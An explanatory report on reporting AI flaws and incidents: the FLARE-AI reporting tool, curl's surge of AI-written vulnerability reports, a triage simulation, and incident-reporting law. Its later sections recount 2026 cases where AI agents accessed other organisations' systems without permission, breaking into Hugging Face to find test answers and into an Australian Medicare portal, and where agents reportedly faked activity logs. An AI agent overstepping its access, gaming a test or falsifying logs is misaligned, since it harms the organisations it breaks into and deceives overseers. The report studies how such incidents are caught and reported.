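The pharmacist would start on FLARE-AI by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is "yes", FLARE-AI ends the normal process and shows advice on which authorities to contact, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. It uses the other two answers to sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The pharmacist would answer "no" to all three questions, so FLARE-AI would classify the report as a hazard and hide the questions about attackers.

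The pharmacist then selects the three chatbots, choosing "unknown" where the version isn't clear. Contact details are optional. The site shows the companies' policies that the flaw might violate. The pharmacist then enters the type of harm, a description and steps for reproducing the problem. Only six fields are compulsory, but someone with more time can fill in up to 30.

The most useful optional detail might be how often the mistake happens. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an earlier proposal for this kind of system, recommended including this figure in reports about a model's outputs. If a chatbot made the mistake in 14 of 50 attempts, its developer could repeat the attempts after a fix and see whether the number had fallen, which a single screenshot would not allow.

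In the eighth and last step, the site turns the answers into a file that software can process, and suggests which developers, coordinating bodies and databases should receive it. The pharmacist can change the selection, or download the file and send it independently. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

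The file also keeps the category the reporter chose, whereas Mastodon drops the category when it forwards a report to another server. FLARE-AI can convert reports into several formats that security organisations already use, so recipients would not have to retype them.

### Who receives the reports

Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with eight named organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the AI Incident Database, and write that several of them have committed to connecting their own systems to it. Helping with the design is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to read the reports, and most of the connections were not working at launch. Zhu and colleagues said that the demo delivered reports only to "a few organizations", which they did not name, that had agreed to receive them. The pharmacist might therefore still have had to send the file to all three chatbot companies.

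Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names one recipient of FLARE-AI's reports, the university's CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with software vulnerabilities. Its experts will review the reports and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. The centre is probably the most valuable recipient when a flaw affects several products, because it can look for the same weakness at companies the reporter never thought of.

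Participation in FLARE-AI is voluntary, and recipients do not have to answer reports. Longpre and colleagues describe the site as a way to coordinate organisations, separate from any legal duty to report. Recipients can send status updates to the reporter, but someone at the receiving end has to enter them.

Nobody has published results on whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting, triage and coordination to future research. A useful study would ask half its volunteers to report flaws through FLARE-AI and the other half to use the separate forms. Researchers could then compare how many affected developers received each report, how many replied, and how many fixed the problem.

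### More copies for people to read

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but warns of a flood of reports, many of which may not be serious (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*).

Sending each report to several organisations could overwhelm reviewers even if no more people report. Suppose 100 people each report a flaw to one organisation, and each report takes 20 minutes to review, or about 33 hours in total. If they each send their report to six organisations, reviewing takes 200 hours for the same flaws. Some of that extra time is worthwhile, because five more organisations learn about a problem that may affect them. But a reporter can add five recipients in a few seconds, which creates another 100 minutes of reviewing.

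Each FLARE-AI report has its own identifier, which helps recipients recognise copies of the same report but not separate reports from 20 people who discover the same flaw. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could overwhelm the system, and suggested using software to compare the reports' meaning. The software would have to be fairly accurate, because two similar reports about wrong doses could have different causes.

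### What happened to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. Support contracts pay for some of its maintainers to work on it full time. In 2025 and early 2026, the team received so many poor security reports written with AI that it stopped paying people for finding vulnerabilities.

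| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January | The team ended the paid bounty and moved reports from HackerOne to GitHub |
| 1 March | It returned to HackerOne, still without rewards |
| April | Poor reports had almost disappeared, but the total was about double the 2025 rate |
| July | The team accepted no vulnerability reports for the whole month |
| 15 September | A researcher using an AI scanner reported a serious flaw |
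| 26 October | The team began handling less serious reports in public |
| 5 November | An AI scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email |

The curl team started the bounty in 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes closing it as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The move to GitHub went badly, and *curl security moves again* (2026) calls it a mistake.

By April, Stenberg no longer considered poor reports a problem. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15–16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the wave of AI reports. Many others identified ordinary bugs. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use.

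Ending the payments may have discouraged people who hoped for easy money, but the AI tools had also improved. In an informal poll, contacts from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed similar trends. Better tools therefore probably explain much of the change. curl's experience cannot show how much ending the bounty contributed, because the team ended it for everyone at once.

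Better reports did not reduce the workload. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that more than one report was arriving per day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The team is done with a false report once it has checked the claim, but for a real vulnerability it also has to judge the severity, write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish an explanation.

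Higher-quality reports can mean more work. Suppose a false report takes half an hour to handle and a real vulnerability takes eight hours. If 5 of 100 reports are real, the team needs about 88 hours. If 15 are real, it needs about 163. Screening out bad reports can't save the additional time, because the team spends it on real vulnerabilities, all of which it wants to fix.

Stenberg was used to working 50 hours a week, but that spring he worked more than ever, and his wife told him she was worried. He wrote that an uncontrolled list of possible security problems "takes a mental toll" and that he was concerned about his colleagues. etn.se's *New problem* quotes a security specialist, Steve M. Hernandez, who thinks the main difficulty is now keeping up with real problems rather than filtering out noise. People can also report the same flaw several days in a row.

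### What the AI tools found

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described the poor reports but also said that AI tools sometimes find flaws other tools miss. AI scans led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

The tools are better at finding mistakes than at judging how serious they are. In May, the team received a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and dismissed the other three as false alarms. Mythos also found about 20 other bugs, with very few false alarms.

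Anthropic later offered a regular scanning service for open-source projects. Its email of 5 November listed 45 vulnerabilities, which the team sorted as follows, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something worth fixing. Only five were vulnerabilities, partly because the team had recently raised its threshold for what counts as one. Only one finding was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the weakness it warned about. Stenberg thought most of the findings were too trivial to affect real users and considered leaving the service.

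But the same service had already found curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the team had rejected all AI-written reports, it would have rejected this one too.

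### Closing the queue for a month

The curl team announced its July break in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). It closed the reporting form and ignored security emails, but continued to serve customers with support contracts. Stenberg later said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to work they enjoyed. Only one person sent a vulnerability report to Stenberg's private address, and no new customers bought support to get around the closure.

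When the break ended, Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from it. The serious flaw reached the team in mid-September, but if someone without a support contract had tried to report it in early July, the team would not have read the report until August. A volunteer database of AI incidents could take a similar break if it told reporters where to send urgent cases, though a hospital would still need someone to read reports of wrong doses.

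Despite the break, all the main maintainers felt overloaded by October, and the team asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities on a public page, where anyone could help assess them. Stenberg acknowledged that each report would take just as much work, and that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. AI incident reports may contain medical details or private conversations, so a database could not publish them all this way.

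curl tests only part of the objection to FLARE-AI. Its reports multiplied because AI made flaws easier to find and write up, while FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send. curl's maintainers can also read and change the program's code, whereas an incident database can't repair a chatbot. But both cases suggest that even good reports can overwhelm the people who receive them.

Forms that deter abuse by taking time to fill in may also stop working. AppealMod's form screened out many abusive Reddit users because it took five minutes to complete, but an AI system can fill in all 30 of FLARE-AI's fields in seconds. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. He asks reporters to write a short first paragraph themselves, which also shows whether they understand the problem. FLARE-AI could add the same request to its form, though it would need to allow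 for people who use AI to write in a second language.

### A simulation of 42 reports a month

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) used a computer simulation to study which reports an overloaded organisation should handle first. They expected the number of AI incidents to outgrow the capacity of the bodies that supervise AI. Their middle forecast was about 1,000 incidents and hazards a month in the OECD's monitor by 2030. The monitor was already adding about that many entries a month in autumn 2026, although some of them may describe older events.

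The simulated organisation receives reports from three sources. "Community" reports come from ordinary users, for example on Reddit. "Crowdsourced" reports come from organised efforts such as public contests to find flaws. The rest come from experts. The number of reports from each source varies randomly around a monthly average.

| Source | Average reports per month | Typical work per report | Problems it reports most |
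|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 4.5 units | Privacy, misinformation, bias |
| Crowdsourced | 12 | 7.4 units | Privacy, misinformation |
| Expert | 5 | 20 units | Security, ethics, long-term effects on society |

The middle column gives medians calculated from the researchers' formulas. Experts send 12% of the reports, but these account for about 35% of the work. The organisation can do only half the incoming work.

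Each report also has a value for potential damage and one for accessibility, which means how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it. Community reports tend to describe accessible problems that do less damage. Expert reports describe problems that are harder to trigger but could be far more damaging. The simulation combines the two values into a priority score:

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

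The logarithm (ln) stops a few extreme reports from dominating. If accessibility is 0.5 and potential damage is 100, the score is 3.9. If the damage is ten times greater, the score rises only to 6.2.

Cebrian and colleagues compared four triage rules. The first handles reports in order of arrival, the second picks them at random, and the third favours those with high priority scores. The fourth also considers priority but spreads the work across types of risk, such as privacy and security. They ran each rule 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three months to set the organisation's capacity.

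| Rule | Average work per report handled | Average potential damage | Average priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8.60 | 181 | 3.25 |
| Random | 8.17 | 205 | 3.22 |
| Priority | 11.18 | 559 | 4.81 |
| Priority spread over risk types | 9.67 | 458 | 4.54 |

The average report handled under the priority rule had about three times the potential damage of one handled first come, first served. But these reports took more work, so the organisation could handle about 23% fewer reports. Overall, it dealt with about 2.4 times as much potential damage per unit of work under the priority rule. Spreading the work over risk types widened coverage and still achieved 95% of the priority rule's result on this measure.

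These results partly follow from the design. Potential damage is part of the priority score, so a rule that selects high scores will select damaging problems. The simulated organisation also knows each report's damage and workload before anyone has reviewed it. Real teams have to estimate both, and curl's team needed several days to discover that only five of 45 claimed vulnerabilities were real.

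The formula for the priority rule also doesn't seem to match the results. It selects the group of reports with the highest total score that fits into the available time, which would favour quick reports. For example, four community reports that each score 4 and take 5 units of work would be chosen over one expert report that scores 6 and takes 20, because their total score is 16. In the results, though, the rule chose reports that took more work than average. That fits the researchers' prose description of the rule, which is to handle the highest-priority risks first. A real team would need to decide which version it wants, because the two could treat ordinary users very differently.

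### How favouring experts could silence other people

Cebrian and colleagues then let the choice of reports affect later reporting. Each source has an incentive level, which rises when the organisation handles a larger share of its reports than expected and falls when it handles a smaller share:

new incentive = old incentive + adjustment speed × (share handled − expected share) × old incentive

Suppose every source starts with an incentive of 1, expects the organisation to handle half of its reports, and has an adjustment speed of 0.1. If the organisation handles 80% of expert reports, the experts' incentive grows by 3% a month and reaches 1.43 after a year. If it handles 30% of community reports, the community's incentive shrinks by 2% a month, to 0.78. If the number of reports changes in proportion, experts would send about seven a month instead of five, and the community about 20 instead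 of 25. These speeds and shares are invented, but incentives moved in the same directions in the simulation. It kept incentives between 0.5 and 1.5, so no source could stop reporting entirely.

In the simulation, each type of risk also becomes less common when the organisation handles reports about it, and returns when neglected. Security problems declined under the expert-focused approach, while problems with user experience and content moderation came back. Only ordinary users report those two types in the simulation, so they would have less incentive to report just as the problems were growing, and the organisation could mistake the drop in reports for improvement.

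This feedback loop is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about real reporters. Interviews with people who flag social media posts support it, but the evidence from Community Notes is inconclusive. The simulation also leaves out replies to reporters. A user whose report has low priority might keep reporting after receiving a short explanation, even if nobody investigates the report further.

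Cebrian and colleagues checked the simulation against real data from WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. They treated 152,296 conversations with toxic content as reports and compared the priority rule with first come, first served. As expected, high-scoring conversations came up earlier under the priority rule. A smaller test on another set of chatbot conversations gave similar results.

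However, nobody had reported these conversations to a supervisor. The researchers estimated both damage and workload from an automated toxicity score, which mainly detects insults, threats and sexual content. A chatbot that politely recommended a fatal dose would score close to zero. The test shows that the sorting method works on a large set of real conversations, but not whether it finds the most harmful ones. The researchers also didn't test the rule that spreads work over risk types, or whether neglected users stop reporting.

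### What each triage rule gains and neglects

A team that sorts reports of AI failures could use any of the four rules, or it could reserve some of its time for each source of reports, though the simulation did not test this. The fourth rule spreads attention across types of risk, so it helps ordinary users only when they report problems that experts don't.

| Rule | Gains | Neglects |
|---|---|---|
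| First come, first served | Is easy to explain, and everyone keeps their place in the queue | Urgent reports that arrive behind a backlog |
| Random | Gives a fair picture of everything people report | Urgent reports, and anyone who is repeatedly unlucky |
| Severity | Deals with the most dangerous problems early | Minor but widespread problems, and severe ones with the wrong score |
| Spread over risk types | Covers problems that a severity score might crowd out | Some severe reports of a common type |
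| Reserved time for each source | Ensures that some reports from ordinary users get a review | Some severe reports from a source that has used up its time |

When people could get hurt, the team should usually review the most severe reports first. In the imagined database, a new report could wait more than six weeks if the team reviewed reports in the order they arrived, which is far too long when a chatbot is scheduling tablets on the wrong days. If ten of the 90 weekly reports were serious, sorting by severity would let the team review all ten in the week they arrived.

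To do this, somebody has to look at every report first. If a quick look takes three minutes, 90 reports take 4.5 of the team's 20 weekly hours. The volunteers could then fully review only 46 reports instead of 60, and the total backlog would grow faster. FLARE-AI's opening questions could save some of that time by separating reports of actual harm from reports of possible harm.

The team should be more careful with reporters' own severity ratings. Stenberg says security researchers almost never understate a problem, so sorting by these ratings would reward exaggeration. Patients might understate a problem if they don't realise that a neatly written dose is dangerous. A volunteer with medical training could check all reports that mention medicines, whatever their rating.

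Even a good severity rule would leave some reports unread indefinitely, because more serious ones would keep arriving. The team could reserve ten of its 46 weekly reviews for randomly chosen low-scoring reports from ordinary users. If two of the ten were serious, the volunteers would know that their scoring was missing important problems and could search the rest of the backlog for similar cases.

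## Official channels and the AI agent incidents of 2026

Volunteers who sort reports of AI incidents have no power over the companies involved, whereas a government can order a company to report and fine it if it doesn't. In 2026, several companies' AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction) entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. In the two best-documented cases, the people affected waited days or months for an explanation, and it is doubtful that any AI law required one.

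### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
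| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed this kind of testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know which AI model was responsible |
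| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It learned whose agents were responsible 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

One team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Reports of AI failures often go no further than the people who first receive them, and in this case that happened within a single well-funded company.

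### How the Medicare report reached the government

OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests after the Hugging Face incident and found that an agent had also broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The first five rows below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The last row comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Guardian*.

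| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From reading it to confirming the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
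| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| From the email to the agency asking OpenAI for details | 10 to 22 September | 12 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it. The company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed report, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short early warning would have let the agency start looking for damage in August.

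The government's part of the delay is more relevant to public reporting channels. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email on a Friday afternoon and began validating it on Monday. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody asked for details until 12 days after the email arrived. A member of the public who found the same flaw would probably have waited at least as long.

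Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), examined reporting obligations and how agencies pass on information.

Other companies besides OpenAI were involved. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

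### Why California's law did not apply

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues set out the law's four categories of critical safety incident, which the table compares with the Hugging Face case.

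| Category in SB 53 | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | Nobody died or was injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody died or was injured |
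| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

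The first three categories clearly don't apply, and LawAI, which analyses AI law, doubts that the breach meets every part of the fourth. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it does. In late August, after the hearing, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This could count as deceiving the developer, but someone would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

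Legislators had chosen a high threshold. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under this approach, an agent that breaks into a company and injures nobody resembles a near miss, although Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace stolen credentials.

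In August, OpenAI asked California to widen the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would probably cover the Hugging Face case, but it would not help someone harmed by a chatbot's advice.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying" with the existing law. The developer initially decides whether an incident meets the definition, so the state may never hear about one it judges too minor.

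### What deadlines can and cannot do

New York and Illinois chose shorter deadlines than California but kept essentially the same definition. The European Union has one set of rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

| Law | Companies must report | Deadline | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2026 |
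| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | December 2027 or August 2028 |

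The last row reflects an amendment in force since July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

The EU definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that this definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face hack. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office anyway. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

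The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that older rules apply in some cases. For example, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

If one of these laws had covered both OpenAI incidents, the reporting period for the Medicare breach would have begun by 12 August. A 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August, both well before the email of 10 September. But no reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

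In the Hugging Face case, whether OpenAI met the reporting deadlines depends on what counts as discovery. If discovery came on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, OpenAI met every deadline by telling the public the next day. If it came on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system, a 72-hour report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. A 15-day report would have been due on 20 July, the same day Hugging Face found out.

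Even a report on 8 July might not have protected Hugging Face. It would have described trouble inside OpenAI and gone to a government office. The office could have helped only if someone there had read the report quickly and pressed OpenAI to stop testing.

### Where people outside the companies can report

SB 53 also lets the public report critical safety incidents to the emergency office. The office must review reports from developers but "may review" those from the public, and the law does not require it to answer them. The office's cybersecurity staff appear to handle this work, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

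Members of the public will rarely have anything to report that qualifies, because most of the behaviour covered by the law happens inside companies, and the exceptions involve death, injury or catastrophe. The doctor whose AI scribe wrote the wrong dose could not use this channel if nobody was hurt. Article 73 would not help either, because it covers harm that has already happened and requires companies to do the reporting.

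Workers at AI companies are more likely to see a qualifying incident. *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports* (Laguerre, 2026) describes a portal that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, opened in September for AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially. Her office can investigate companies, so it can act on the reports. An employee who saw colleagues dismiss an alert like the one of 27 June could report this through the portal instead of going to the press. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but the late amendments removed contractors from that protection.

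California's emergency office may learn more from developers than the public does. The largest developers must send it confidential summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Incident reports also go to the state, with no duty to publish them. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents a volunteer database from using the information to warn others.

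Neither state appears to have published how many outside reports it receives, how long staff take to read them or how many people get an answer. The Medicare inbox is unusually well documented for an official channel, and only because senators and journalists wanted to know what had gone wrong.

### A hotline for AI agents

AI agents may also see failures before people do. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the improvised message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two new hotlines that let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

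Even a low rate of reporting could be useful. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the message board, there would have been a 70% chance of at least one report. But agents running on the same model tend to behave alike, so they might all report it or all stay silent. The research on diffusion of responsibility is based on people, so its results may not carry over to AI agents.

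False reports could be a bigger problem than unreported incidents. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and in 1 of every 10,000 an agent wrongly reports another agent. That makes 100 false reports a day, more than the imagined database receives in a week. An agent that would fake its own logs might also send misleading reports. The reporting agent may have finished its task and shut down before anyone reads its report, so replies and requests for evidence would have to go to the company running it.

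### Learning from incidents or punishing them

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and identifies seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make. The last column applies these choices to SB 53.

| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
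|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Some of both, with fines of up to $1 million |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, workers, users, victims, governments and others | Developers and the public report to the state |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly safety, with some security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
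| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The state knows which developer reported |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing information, publishing it, auditing or taking regulatory action | State review, with no automatic publication |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for different designs. People are less likely to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The American aviation regulator therefore has NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system. NASA can promise anonymity and offer some protection from liability.

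OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident without waiting for a legal order, and California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office then opened investigations. Another company might conclude that saying nothing is safer. But if governments never investigated, companies could disclose only the parts that made them look responsible.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Governments would have to decide what that protection covers. Protecting a company from a fine for discovering an incident late, for example, might encourage honesty, but protecting it from lawsuits by the people it harmed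 would be much harder to justify.

The METR and Redwood inquiry shows why investigators' independence matters. OpenAI chose to give the two organizations access and limited their work to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Their report therefore could not settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June, a question that an investigator with legal powers could have asked.

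CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent investigation agency before California passed SB 53. It wanted mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Its review of other sectors found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. CSET calls its framework "federated", but unlike in the fediverse, one authority would set minimum requirements for everyone.

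CSET's single framework would make reports easier to combine. Wei and Heim are more open to several systems, each with its own purpose and audience, because a frightened employee and an injured patient need different things. The two ideas are compatible if the separate systems share identifiers and basic fields, as FLARE-AI attempts for flaw reports.

Wei and Heim also consider independent databases too weak to rely on, since they often lack technical information and industry support. That is a fair criticism of the AI Incident Database, but official channels did no better in these cases. GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. Outside records remain useful at least until governments publish more of what they receive.

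### Who should have to report, and how much

GovAI's brief focuses on the developers of the most advanced models and recommends extending their reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under that change, both OpenAI cases would have been reportable if governments had set the threshold low enough.

That threshold would determine the workload. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. If one run in ten million involved a near miss worth reporting, a billion runs would produce 100 reports. If regulators lowered the threshold so that one run in 100,000 qualified, the same runs would produce 10,000 reports. Developers could summarise repeated failures in one report, but someone independent would need to check a sample of the originals to see whether the summaries left out anything serious.

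In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that focusing on frontier developers would miss too much. They criticise New York's RAISE Act for defining the models it covers by the money and computing power needed to train them. A smaller model can still be dangerous if it acts with little supervision and can use other software. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread.

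Developers also can't see what happens after someone downloads an open model and runs it privately. If a hospital's AI scribe used such a model on the hospital's own computers, the model's developer would have no record of the wrong doses. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone involved in deployment, which would include the scribe's maker and the hospital. GovAI's rules would have helped more with the OpenAI incidents, where one company ran the agents and held most of the evidence.

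A wider reporting duty would cover many organisations that have never filed such a report. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier and strong rules on conflicts of interest. A hospital could, for example, send a report directly from the software its doctors use to correct notes. As with FLARE-AI, easier reporting would also mean more reports for someone to read.
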